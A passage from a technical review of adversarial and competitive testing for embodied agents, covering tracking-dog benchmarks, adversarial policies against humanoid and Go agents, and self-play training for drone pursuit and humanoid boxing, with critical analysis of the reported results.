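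CoMaTrack is also the name of the tracker that Liu and colleagues trained, and of their training method. Two dogs start from the same policy, which a model with 3 billion parameters learned by imitating expert tracks. They then improve by trial and error in the same scene, with different rewards. For both, the main term depends on the distance $d$ to the person:

$$r_{\text{distance}} = w \cdot \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d-d_{\text{opt}}}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\right)$$

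Here $w$ is the weight of the term and $\sigma$ is the tolerance, which is 0.75 metres for the tracker. The preferred distance $d_{\text{opt}}$ is 2.25 metres for the tracker and 1.25 metres for the rival. The tracker earns more reward for facing the person and for staying in the right zone over consecutive steps. It loses reward for collisions and for coming dangerously close to the rival.

The rival's reward, as Liu and colleagues describe it, contains no term for the tracker's failure, whereas the target in the 2021 game gained exactly what the tracker lost. Both dogs' preferred distances lie inside the 1–3 metre band that counts as proper following, so they can collect their full distance rewards at the same time, one behind the other. They get in each other's way because of where they walk. If both are directly behind the person, the rival is a metre in front of the tracker and in its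 line of sight. Liu and colleagues write that the rival "implicitly interferes" by hiding the person, crossing the tracker's path or blocking it.

The rival in the benchmark is milder still, because it runs the policy from the imitation stage rather than the one later trained to press in to 1.25 metres. The tested dog therefore faces an ordinary follower with a frozen policy and a half-metre head start.

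### What the fall in scores can show

Liu and colleagues tested two trackers, their own and Uni-NaVid, an earlier vision-language-action model for navigation. They compared against Uni-NaVid alone because no other baseline had publicly available weights. The table sets the results beside the scores for the same task without a second dog:

| | Single target, no second dog | CoMaTrack-Bench |
|---|---|---|
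| Uni-NaVid: success | 53.3% | 42.4% |
| Uni-NaVid: tracking rate | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| Uni-NaVid: collisions | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| CoMaTrack: success | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| CoMaTrack: tracking rate | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| CoMaTrack: collisions | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Both trackers do worse with another dog in the scene, apparently mainly because they collide more often. Success requires avoiding collisions, so each episode with a collision should also be a failure. If so, Uni-NaVid failed without colliding in 34.1% of episodes when alone and 33.8% with the second dog, which means all of its extra failures correspond to extra collisions. For CoMaTrack, collisions account for 4.6 of the 7.1 points lost.

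Some episodes may have changed category, for example if Uni-NaVid hit the second dog in runs where it would otherwise have lost the person later. Still, one would expect the same pattern from putting any large object half a metre in front of a robot that is about to walk forward, so the pattern is weak evidence that the rival's pursuit of the person hurt Uni-NaVid's performance.

Separate results for the three versions of the second dog would help settle this, but the reported scores are not broken down by version. If the 85.0% is an equally weighted average, and the stationary and random dogs did not lower CoMaTrack's success rate, then its success rate against the rival was about 71%. But the same average is also possible if the stationary dog caused the entire drop and the rival had no effect.

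The size of Uni-NaVid's drop also depends on the baseline. In *TrackVLA*, Uni-NaVid scored 25.7% on the single-target task, with collisions in 41.9% of episodes. The 53.3% comes from the benchmark's code repository, where Wang and colleagues announced support for the newly open-sourced Uni-NaVid in October 2025. All three of Liu and colleagues' baseline scores match the repository's, so they probably took them from there and ran only the new test themselves. Neither baseline involves an opponent, yet they differ by 27.6 points, two and a half times the drop after the second dog was added. Measured against the *TrackVLA* baseline, Uni-NaVid would seem to have improved with a rival present. A standard protocol therefore has to require, among other rules, that both halves of a before-and-after comparison use the same weights and code.

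Comparison with one outside baseline, Uni-NaVid, can show that the benchmark is not trivial and isn't hard only for its makers' own model, but not much about why CoMaTrack does better. CoMaTrack trained alongside a second dog that started from the same policy the benchmark uses for the rival. Liu and colleagues label the results "zero-shot", which is fair if it refers to the episodes, but CoMaTrack had already encountered this kind of opponent in training. The two models also differ in size and in how they move, since Uni-NaVid chooses from a fixed set of actions while CoMaTrack plans continuous paths.

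It isn't clear whether Uni-NaVid or CoMaTrack is more robust to the second dog. Uni-NaVid's success rate fell by more percentage points, but its failure rate rose by only about a quarter, from 46.7% to 57.6% of episodes, while CoMaTrack's nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.0%.

The 7.1 points can be compared with CoMaTrack's results on the other EVT-Bench tasks, where it succeeded in 74.2% of distracted episodes and 57.5% of ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous episodes, bystanders who looked like the target but were not acting against the robot lowered its success rate by 34.6 points.

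### Whether practising against a rival helps

Liu and colleagues compared three stages of their own model. After imitation alone, it succeeded in 88.2% of episodes and collided in 3.1%. After further training by trial and error without another dog, it succeeded in 89.5% and collided in 2.2%. When that further training included the rival dog, it succeeded in 92.1% and collided in 0.9%.

The last row is identical to CoMaTrack's ordinary single-target result, including the tracking rate, so the comparison apparently had no opponent in the scene. It is useful evidence that training against a rival improves tracking in undisturbed conditions, but it can't show that such training makes a tracker more robust to rivals. To test that, Liu and colleagues would have to run the models from the two earlier stages on CoMaTrack-Bench. Those models would also be better baselines than Uni-NaVid because they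 share CoMaTrack's size, cameras and planning method.

If each row covers all 1,405 single-target test episodes, the 2.6-point gain from adding the rival is slightly more than chance variation between episodes would explain (the 95% margin is about 2.1 points). The 1.3-point gain from training alone is small enough to be chance. The table gives one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Adding the rival also changed the reward, because the tracker's penalty for getting too close to the rival exists only in the version with two dogs. Either change could have contributed to the drop in collisions.

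Liu and colleagues conclude more broadly that competition, not model size, drives robust generalisation, because their 3-billion-parameter model beats earlier ones with 7 billion. But their model had already reached 88.2% before it faced any competitor, ahead of TrackVLA's 85.1%, so competition accounts for at most the last few points of its score. The model also has four cameras, facing front, back, left and right. Wang and colleagues list TrackVLA's narrow view, typically 90 degrees, among its limitations and suggest adding cameras to make tracking more robust.

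They also examined how success changed during training with each version of the second dog. In their discussion, they write that the stationary dog brings marginal gains, the random dog makes performance worse and the rival helps most. In their conclusion, they say that performance improves step by step from the stationary dog to the random one to the rival. Both accounts put the rival first, but they disagree about random motion. The first account, in which random motion doesn't help, fits better with the 2021 study, in which Zhong and colleagues added two randomly walking distractors to the training of two older trackers and saw only marginal improvement.

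### Evasion, deception and contest

Liu and colleagues justify CoMaTrack-Bench by arguing that earlier benchmarks lack "intentional evasion, strategic deception, or contested pursuit." Their benchmark partly provides contested pursuit but includes hardly any intentional evasion or strategic deception.

The target, taken from EVT-Bench's single-target episodes, walks from point to point as it does there and doesn't evade. At most, it steers around a dog that gets too close. AD-VAT tests evasion much more directly, because its target learns to escape the follower and can see what the follower sees.

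The second robot dog is unlikely to mislead the tested one, because it is hard to mistake for the person in the instruction and its training does not reward creating a false impression. The lookalike distractors of 2021 come closer to deception, because they learned to stand where the tracker expected its target.

The two robots compete in the sense that both try to occupy roughly the same space behind one person. But the rival learned only to follow people, so it would hold its place against another dog only by accident. To test whether its reactions matter, one could record its path in an episode and replay that path while the tested dog runs the episode again. If trackers score the same against the recording as against the live rival, the rival is acting as a moving obstacle on an awkward route.

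A stronger version would reward the rival when the tested dog fails, as researchers do when they train opponents against one particular agent. The 2021 game suggests that without a penalty for collisions, such a rival would probably learn to stand in the dog's way. The benchmark would then need a rule on contact for its scores to be meaningful.

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues claim to offer the first open-source benchmark of competitive tracking that runs in Habitat and uses language instructions, which may well be true. Elsewhere in the paper, they drop those qualifications and call it the first open-source benchmark for competitive tracking, which is harder to defend. The GitHub account zfw1226 (2019) published the training and testing code for AD-VAT, including the escaping target, seven years earlier. AD-VAT's three-dimensional environments belong to the same UnrealCV collection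 that Liu and colleagues list among the passive benchmarks. In the second version of their paper, they still write that the benchmark code "will be available." An outside tester needs that code to learn how the random dog moves and how the three versions are combined in the average.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their opponents' strategies are "bounded by simulated priors and may not reflect real-world dynamics." They also ran CoMaTrack on a real robot dog, a Unitree Go2, and showed it following people past lookalikes, around an obstacle and through a dark, cramped space. These trials do not address the limitation, because they are presented as examples without success rates and none includes a second robot competing for the person.

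## Opponents trained against one particular agent

The second dog in CoMaTrack-Bench runs the same policy whichever tracker it meets. A tester can instead train a new opponent for each tested agent and reward it only when that agent fails. Gleave and colleagues set out the procedure in 2019:

1. The tester freezes the tested agent's policy.
2. The tester makes the frozen agent part of the opponent's environment.
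3. The opponent earns reward when the agent fails. Gleave and colleagues gave a single reward at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.
4. The opponent practises within a budget. Theirs was 20 million time steps with PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.
5. The tester freezes the opponent too and runs a fresh set of episodes. Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pairing.

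They trained five opponents from different random starting points and kept the best. Choosing the best suits a worst-case test, but that opponent's high score may be partly luck, so the fresh episodes in step 5 are important.

The reward in step 3 can also change with the opponent's win rate $w$. For a humanoid sumo game, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives staying upright a weight of $0.7(1-w)$ and fighting a weight of $0.3+0.7w$, so the opponent learns mostly to stand while it rarely wins and mostly to attack once it wins often.

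### Humanoids that win lying down

The founding experiment used four games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, the last player standing wins, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged bodies. The players under test, released by Trapit Bansal and colleagues in 2018, had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The new opponents trained for less than 3% as long. Each player received the positions of its opponent's joints directly rather than through cameras.

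In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while one trained specifically against the runner won 86%. This second blocker never stood up but dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a constant value, typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else:

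| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Trained against this runner | 86% | at most 1% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does worse against an ordinary blocker but almost always beats one trained against it. The runner had been losing to the trained blocker because of what it observed, since that blocker barely obstructed it. The test also shows that the task was still possible, which is often hard to establish when an opponent wins.

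Results in the other games were less one-sided. A sumo player that lies down loses at once, so the opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three tested players fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the opponent won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a player who fell before being touched lost instead of getting a draw. Some of the 88% might have been draws under the original rule.

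The method did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent controls 24 of the numbers the agent observes, and an ant controls 15. But they compared only these two kinds of body, and the ant's four legs also make it harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the blocker that beat it cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the retrained runner lost its skill against ordinary blockers, and mixing them into the retraining only partly fixed this. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the procedure against the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying in the way and tripping the runner. Apparently, seeing a body on the ground no longer disrupted the runner's play, but the runner still had difficulty getting past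 one.

### Why bad play can win

An ordinary player has to cope with a range of opponents, so its training favours general skill. The trained blocker had to beat only one runner, and it was rewarded for standing up only if that helped it win.

Through training, the opponent had learned the particular unfamiliar positions that make this runner fall. Unfamiliarity alone isn't enough. Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and another that lay lifeless, and both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. They also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the tested agent's network during ordinary games. Activity against the trained opponent was the least likely under this model, but activity against the random one was only slightly more likely. The two opponents were therefore almost equally unfamiliar to the runner, yet the trained one won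 86% of games and the random one under 1%.

In Kick and Defend, by contrast, the random and lifeless opponents won 30% to 50% of games, because a kicker that often misses will lose even when the goal is undefended. A tester who doesn't try such opponents could mistake the agent's ordinary failures for the effects of an attack.

### Freezing a robot from across the road

Eugene Lim and Harold Soh tested whether such attacks depend on the agents having complicated bodies. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walks around on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The person therefore can't touch the robot or its boxes, and is irrelevant to the task. The robot receives the exact positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each agent is holding.

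Lim and Soh trained five robots that differed only in their random starting points, each alongside a person who took random steps. A robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 per time step, up to 500 steps. All five came close to the maximum of 6 points. Lim and Soh then trained three hostile versions of the person against each robot, for as many steps as the robot had trained.

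Mean scores fell by up to 126%. A fall of more than 100% is possible because scores can be negative, and a robot that does nothing for a whole episode scores −2.5. Typically the person loitered in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped moving. In one episode, the robot froze on its way to its second box and stayed there until time ran out.

This result suggests that the training partner is a more likely cause than faulty vision or the large number of joints in a humanoid body, because the opponent here controlled little more than two coordinates and the robot had their exact values. A training partner who takes random single steps mostly stays near the starting point, so the robots had rarely encountered anyone at the edge of the map.

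Lim and Soh tested this by training new robots beside a person who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, and so covered much more ground. These robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points against the hostile versions, so the effect had essentially disappeared. Lim and Soh don't make clear whether they trained new opponents against the new robots. If they reused the old ones, the result shows only that the old attacks had stopped working.

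The attacks also carried over between robots. One robot's mean score fell by 6.05 points against a person trained to disrupt a different robot. Some opponents trained against other robots were more disruptive than the one trained against the robot being tested, while others had much less effect. All five robots shared a design, a training algorithm and a training partner, so these results don't show how well an attack would carry over to another manufacturer's robot.

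### Go, the best-measured case

Researchers have measured these attacks most thoroughly in Go, which involves no balance, sensors or physical contact. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends partly on how many search steps, called visits, it makes before each move.

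Wang and colleagues' first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. A simple ban on early passing stopped this, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo often predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until a move or so before the capture.

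This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level Wang and colleagues estimate to be well beyond the best human players. At 10 million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs, who aren't fooled by its trick.

KataGo's flaw makes it much less plausible that better agents would be free of the kind of weaknesses found in the humanoid players, which were clumsy by human standards. It also shows that a long record of strong play is poor evidence of robustness, because people had used the program for years without exploiting the flaw.

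### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of defending a Go program. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from hand-written positions containing such rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

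The first two defences worked well against the attacks they trained on. In the nine-round defence, for example, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each round's attacker when it could search. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, most of them starting from earlier ones:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
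| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack on the December 2023 network took 6% of the computing power used to train that network, and the elongated-ring attack took less than 5%. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, although it had not trained against it, so the weakness is not limited to one network design.

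Most of the new attacks are variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer says that the elongated ring and the attack on the vision transformer belong to the original family, and doubts that the specific variant an attacker finds is very significant. This makes the defences look worse in one respect, because KataGo only had to recognise a slightly different form of a shape it had already trained on.

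Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so a published opponent goes out of date just as a published list of perturbations does. A benchmark could instead publish its training procedure and train a new opponent for each entry, but this would make scores harder to compare.

### Robot tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot studies use parts of the procedure, but they often don't train a new opponent against the finished agent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had robot dogs play a touchdown game, in which each dog tries to reach the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They scored each policy by its result against its strongest opponent in a pool of policies from nine training methods. Their own method lost to its strongest opponent by a net 11% of games (losses minus wins), while the other eight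 lost to theirs by 54% to 75%.

Wu and colleagues call this empirical exploitability, but every policy in the pool had learned to play the game in general, not to beat one frozen competitor. The runner in You Shall Not Pass would also have done fairly well on such a test, since the ordinary blocker beat it less than half the time.

They also tested real robots against a person. Their robot reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and held out in 7 of 10 defences, more than any of the four alternatives. Unlike a fixed pool of opponents, a person can look for weaknesses, but ten attempts leave little time to find one. A result of 7 out of 10 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

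*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test much closer to the 2019 procedure, in a two-player fighting game. The opponents trained until they stopped improving, and then won more than half their games against agents from every training method in the comparison. Against agents trained with one widely used method, they won 96% of games on one side and 91% on the other.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) found a pattern like the one in Go when it set attackers against the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. Over eight generations, new attacks defeated earlier defences, defenders partly recovered and some failures persisted. Each robot had only one such run, so it is hard to know how typical the sequence was. The attackers targeted the robots' software, and there was no opponent in the scene. The term "adversarial policy" does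 not always mean there is one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, applies it to several attacks that appear to work through a vision-language-action model's images or instructions.

### Are these opponents too strange to matter?

A delivery robot will not meet anything much like a humanoid writhing on the ground, so critics can reasonably object that testing against one measures failures nobody will ever see. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) addresses this objection by letting testers adjust how strange the opponent's behavior is.

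In their simulation, a robot arm scratches an itch for a seated person, and only the person knows where the itch is. The researchers trained hostile versions of the person to maximise

$$-R(\pi,\nu) - \lambda\, D(\nu,\nu_{\text{normal}})$$

where $R$ is the reward the robot $\pi$ earns with a person who behaves according to $\nu$, and $D$ measures how far that behaviour departs from normal. At $\lambda=0$ the person is purely hostile, and as $\lambda$ grows the person moves more and more normally. Repeating the training at many values of $\lambda$ gives a curve that shows how badly the robot can do at each level of naturalness.

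The robots succeeded almost every time with the simulated person they had trained with, but they failed often against trained opponents whose motions a classifier judged normal 40% to 80% of the time. The researchers then had eight newcomers use two of the robots in virtual reality, and one researcher deliberately tried to make the robots fail. At the same level of naturalness, the trained opponents caused worse failures than the newcomers or the researcher did. Fifteen other people compared the trained opponents' motions with the newcomers' and saw little difference in how close they were to normal.

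This is a good answer to the claim that targeted opponents find only absurd failures. He and colleagues acknowledge one large weakness. "Normal" meant similar to a simulated person, so the curve is only as realistic as that simulation.

The objection is stronger in cooperative tasks, because a partner can always make the task fail by refusing to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this by requiring the hostile partner's policy to be a best response to some other policy. The hostile partner must therefore act in a way that would make sense with at least one possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage.

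### Does the attacker need too much access?

Few real attackers could play millions of practice games against somebody else's robot. Wang and colleagues' opponent could also query KataGo's network about any position while planning its moves. Attackers' limited access matters much less for testing an agent than for predicting attacks, because developers have unlimited access to their own agent and can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

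An attacker could also practise on a substitute for the target agent, but the evidence that this works is mixed. The Go opponent trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its planning assumed that it was facing KataGo, so it kept mispredicting the other programs' moves. Fixed attacks on robot arms can carry over much better. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimised a printed patch against FastWAM and then tried it unchanged on four other policies. The success rate of one of them, LaWAM, fell from 99% to about 37% with the more effective version of the patch. But a patch doesn't have to respond to what the robot does next, so this is weak evidence that an opponent's behaviour would carry over.

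People transferred the Go attack more successfully than the program that discovered it did. A Go expert among Wang and colleagues learned the ring strategy by studying the recorded games. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Other players later beat several more programs the same way. Once somebody with full access to an agent has found a weakness, others may be able to exploit it without any access, if they can understand it.

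Understanding a weakness may not be enough to exploit it if doing so takes precise execution. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* shows the same expert beating the December 2023 version of KataGo when it was limited to a single visit per move, but notes that more search demands a precision that people find difficult to learn. The precision needed may vary widely among robots. Almost anyone could stand at the corner that froze Lim and Soh's robot, and the researcher in He and colleagues' study made one robot arm spin out of control just by extending an arm. Copying a humanoid's exact contortions would be much harder.

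### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, at least in the simulator, but an attack may fail either because the agent is robust or because the attack is poor.

In three of the nine rounds of the Go experiment, the attacker did relatively badly against the version of KataGo it was training to beat. The attacker from the final round, which had trained for longer, beat all three of those versions, which might have been judged robust from the earlier results alone. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

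How vulnerable an agent appears can depend on the attacker. The elongated-ring attack stopped improving at a 4% win rate against the final defended version when the program used 4,096 visits. The final-round attacker won 42% of games against the same version even when the program used 65,536 visits, 16 times as many.

Attackers can also stay weak when they train alongside the agent. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid movement, warns that an attacker rewarded only for the robot's loss may stop improving, and that the robot then specialises in resisting a weak opponent. The study instead rewards the attacker specifically for causing safety failures.

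A failed attack is more informative if the same method has beaten a comparable agent. The method had beaten the original KataGo, so the 4% result suggests that the defence made this kind of attack harder. Gleave and colleagues' weak results with ants are more ambiguous, since the method had no clear success with that body. To avoid this ambiguity, the *Program-Level* experiments first ran each attack on an undefended robot and excluded any that did no harm there, since those attacks couldn't show whether a defence worked.

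Testers can also train the opponent from several random starting points, continue until it stops improving, and report the training budget along with the win rate. They could then say that an opponent with a given kind of access and amount of training failed to beat the agent. This helps compare two agents under the same conditions, but an opponent trained for twice as long or from a different starting point might still win.

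## Opponents learned through self-play: drones and boxing humanoids

Training a new opponent against every agent is a demanding test, but it takes a new training run each time. Self-play produces opponents as a by-product, because any version of an agent saved during training can later serve as a frozen opponent. Recent studies have used self-play to train drones that chase each other and humanoid robots that box. The opponents these agents meet in training heavily influence what they learn.

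### Four ways to choose a training opponent

In simple self-play, the latest versions of the two agents train against each other. This doesn't require storing old opponents, but an agent can forget how to handle a strategy once its opponent stops using it. Fictitious self-play keeps frozen copies from earlier in training and picks opponents from them with equal probability.

Equal probability spends a lot of practice on opponents that the agent already beats. Failure-prioritised sampling picks an opponent more often if the agent tends to fail against it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, use this rule for drones:

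$$p_i = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{f_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j f_j^{\beta}} + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of meeting saved opponent $i$, $f_i$ is the agent's recent failure rate against it, and $K$ is the number of saved opponents. Tang and colleagues set $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. If an agent fails against three saved opponents 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, it meets them in about 57%, 30% and 12% of episodes. Because of the last term, the agent occasionally meets even opponents it always beats.

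A fourth method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works out the probabilities by solving a small game:

1. Play every saved policy on one side against every saved policy on the other, and put the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each side picks one saved policy. Find a mixture for each side, meaning a set of probabilities that the other side's saved policies can't exploit much.
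3. Train a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

PSRO costs more than the other methods because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of saved policies.

### Drones that keep each other in sight

Tang and colleagues compared the first three methods on a chase between two four-rotor drones (quadrotors). The simulated arena is 6 × 6 × 3 metres, with no obstacles. Each drone receives its own position, orientation and velocity, along with ten steps of the other drone's relative position and orientation. When the other drone is not visible, a placeholder replaces its data.

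The pursuer tries to keep the evader in view without touching it. The evader counts as in view if it is within 3 metres and inside a cone-like region 60 degrees wide and 60 degrees high in front of the pursuer. The main rewards at each step are

$$r_{\text{pursuer}} = 6 - \tilde d, \qquad r_{\text{evader}} = 6 + \tilde d$$

where $\tilde d$ is the distance between the drones in metres if the evader is in view, and 6 if it is not. These two rewards always add to 12, so one drone gains what the other loses. Both drones also pay penalties for flying too fast, nearing the walls or coming within 1.2 metres of each other.

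To follow progress under simple self-play, Tang and colleagues saved both drones at intervals and ran every saved pursuer against every saved evader from the same training run. This kind of cross-play table lets a reader hold one opponent fixed and see how successive versions of the other drone do against it. The entries below are in-view rates, the share of time steps on which the pursuer had the evader in view:

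| Pursuer saved after | Evader saved after | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 updates | 10,000 updates | 0.728 | 0.712 |
| 20,000 updates | 10,000 updates | 0.551 | 0.456 |
| About 30,000 updates | 10,000 updates | 0.536 | 0.427 |
| About 30,000 updates | About 30,000 updates | 0.909 | 0.793 |

The pursuer was getting worse against the evader from 10,000 updates, even as its in-view rate against the current evader reached 0.909. Testing only the current pair would have suggested that it was improving.

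The comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the pursuer from 10,000 updates had just been training against the same evader. Later pursuers may have lost an advantage specific to that evader rather than general skill. But the evader also got worse against a scripted pursuer that was not its partner in this training. The scripted pursuer's in-view rate fell from 0.095 at the start to 0.040 after 2,000 updates, then rose to 0.123 by the end. So the learned pursuer's final 0.909 may partly reflect the evader becoming easier to follow.

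### Rankings that change with the opponent

Tang and colleagues then compared the three methods after about 30,000 updates, with two training runs for each:

| Training method | Its pursuers against a scripted evader | Its pursuers against evaders from fictitious self-play | A scripted pursuer against its evaders (lower is better for the evader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple self-play | 0.849 | 0.682 | 0.123 |
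| Fictitious self-play | 0.830 | 0.702 | 0.061 |
| Failure-prioritised | 0.869 | 0.773 | 0.053 |

Simple self-play produced the worst evaders against the scripted pursuer, but the best against learned pursuers from all three methods, weighted equally. The scripted pursuer is poorly suited to measuring fine differences, since it flies at no more than 0.5 metres per second and rarely detects any learned evader. Even so, a benchmark that used only this pursuer would have ranked the methods very differently from one that used learned pursuers.

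Simple self-play also produced the best pursuers on the equally weighted average, although failure-prioritised pursuers did better against two of the three groups of evaders, all but the group from simple self-play. Each method contributed two pursuers and two evaders, so two of the four pairings within a method match drones from the same training run. In simple self-play, those drones had trained directly against each other. Leaving out the same-run pairings would make the average a fairer measure of how the pursuers handle unfamiliar evaders.

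Some of these differences could also be due to chance, since each method was run twice. Simple self-play's 0.682 has a standard deviation of 0.125 across its four pairings, which is larger than the gap between it and the 0.773 at the bottom of the same column.

### Ten real flights

Tang and colleagues also flew a learned pursuer and evader on two real quadrotors in an arena 6 metres square and 2 metres high. After preliminary flights with several policies, they chose one pair trained by simple self-play and saved after 6,700 updates. They analysed 876 seconds of flight from ten trials, all of which ended without a crash. The mean in-view rate was 0.641, close to the 0.638 in matched simulations, but the real rate varied about three times as much between trials (standard deviation 0.164 against 0.056).

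This is good evidence that the flight control works outside the simulator, but it shows little about whether the pursuer could find and follow a drone with its own sensors. Motion-capture equipment around the arena updated the drones' positions 200 times a second. The pursuer's view was calculated from these positions, so no onboard camera had to pick out a small, fast object against a cluttered background. Tang and colleagues leave onboard vision and obstacles to future work.

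The flights also used only one pair of policies, so a rate of 0.641 could come from a good pursuer and a good evader or from two mediocre ones. Distinguishing these cases would require flights against other opponents.

### A pursuer that could not catch a hovering drone

Another drone study shows more starkly what can go wrong when an agent trains only against its latest opponent. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pursuer that carries a net and an evader of equal agility. They compared the pursuer with two standard guidance rules. Pure pursuit flies straight at the target, and fast-response proportional navigation is a relative of the rules that guide missiles. Each entry gives the share of 10,000 simulated episodes that ended in a catch within ten seconds, in an arena measuring 40 × 40 × 14 metres:

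| Pursuer | Hovering drone | Scripted evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned pursuer | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

Of the three pursuers, the learned one did best against the evader it had trained with and by far the worst against a drone that stayed still. It ran out of time in 74% of the hovering episodes. Hovering was a much better defence against this pursuer than the evasion the target had learned.

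Gavin and colleagues suggest that the pursuer had overfitted to an evader that always flees. They add that the pursuer had no record of past observations, so it could not tell that the target was staying still. The missing history can't be the whole explanation, because the two guidance rules also used only the target's current position and velocity. That information was enough to catch the hovering drone, but the pursuer had not learned to use it. A separate pursuer trained in a much smaller arena caught the hovering drone 90.7% of the time. Gavin and colleagues think the walls there probably made the evader slow down more often during training, which gave the pursuer some practice with nearly stationary targets.

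They propose training against a wider range of opponents as a remedy. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests one version of this. The pursuer must come within 10 centimetres of the evader. The training method resembles PSRO, but it estimates each saved opponent's difficulty instead of solving the full table. It chooses opponents uniformly 70% of the time and by difficulty the other 30%, and keeps some scripted opponents in the pool throughout.

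Sánchez Roncero and colleagues scored each method by its success rate in its weaker role, pursuer or evader, against final policies from the other two methods. Over three training runs, the average score was 0.59 for the prioritised method, 0.40 for uniform sampling and 0.27 for training against the latest opponent. In *AgilePE*, by contrast, simple self-play had the best averages. The two studies used different tasks and training schedules, but the choice of opponents may also matter, because Sánchez Roncero and colleagues left each method's own policies out of its score.

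Even the prioritised pursuer had some trouble with hovering targets. The sampling rule scored hovering, circling and figure-eight flight as a single opponent. Once the pursuer could catch the moving targets, the shared difficulty score fell, and hovering targets, though still in the training pool, appeared too rarely for the pursuer to get enough practice. When the researchers gave hovering its own score, the pursuer caught hovering drones reliably again.

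The researchers also made 42 flights with real drones, a few of them against a human-piloted drone. The pursuer trained with prioritised sampling caught the evader trained the same way in all five attempts. It caught the evader trained with uniform sampling in two of five attempts, and twice flew out of the arena. Five attempts against each evader are too few to show which is harder to catch.

### How RoboStriker learned to box

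Boxing adds physical contact, and a robot can lose by falling over. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to copy motions recorded from professional boxers. They then compressed these skills into 32 numbers that a decoder network turns into joint movements. The boxing policy chooses those numbers, so it explores boxing-like motions rather than arbitrary joint movements. It practised against a stationary opponent before moving on to self-play.

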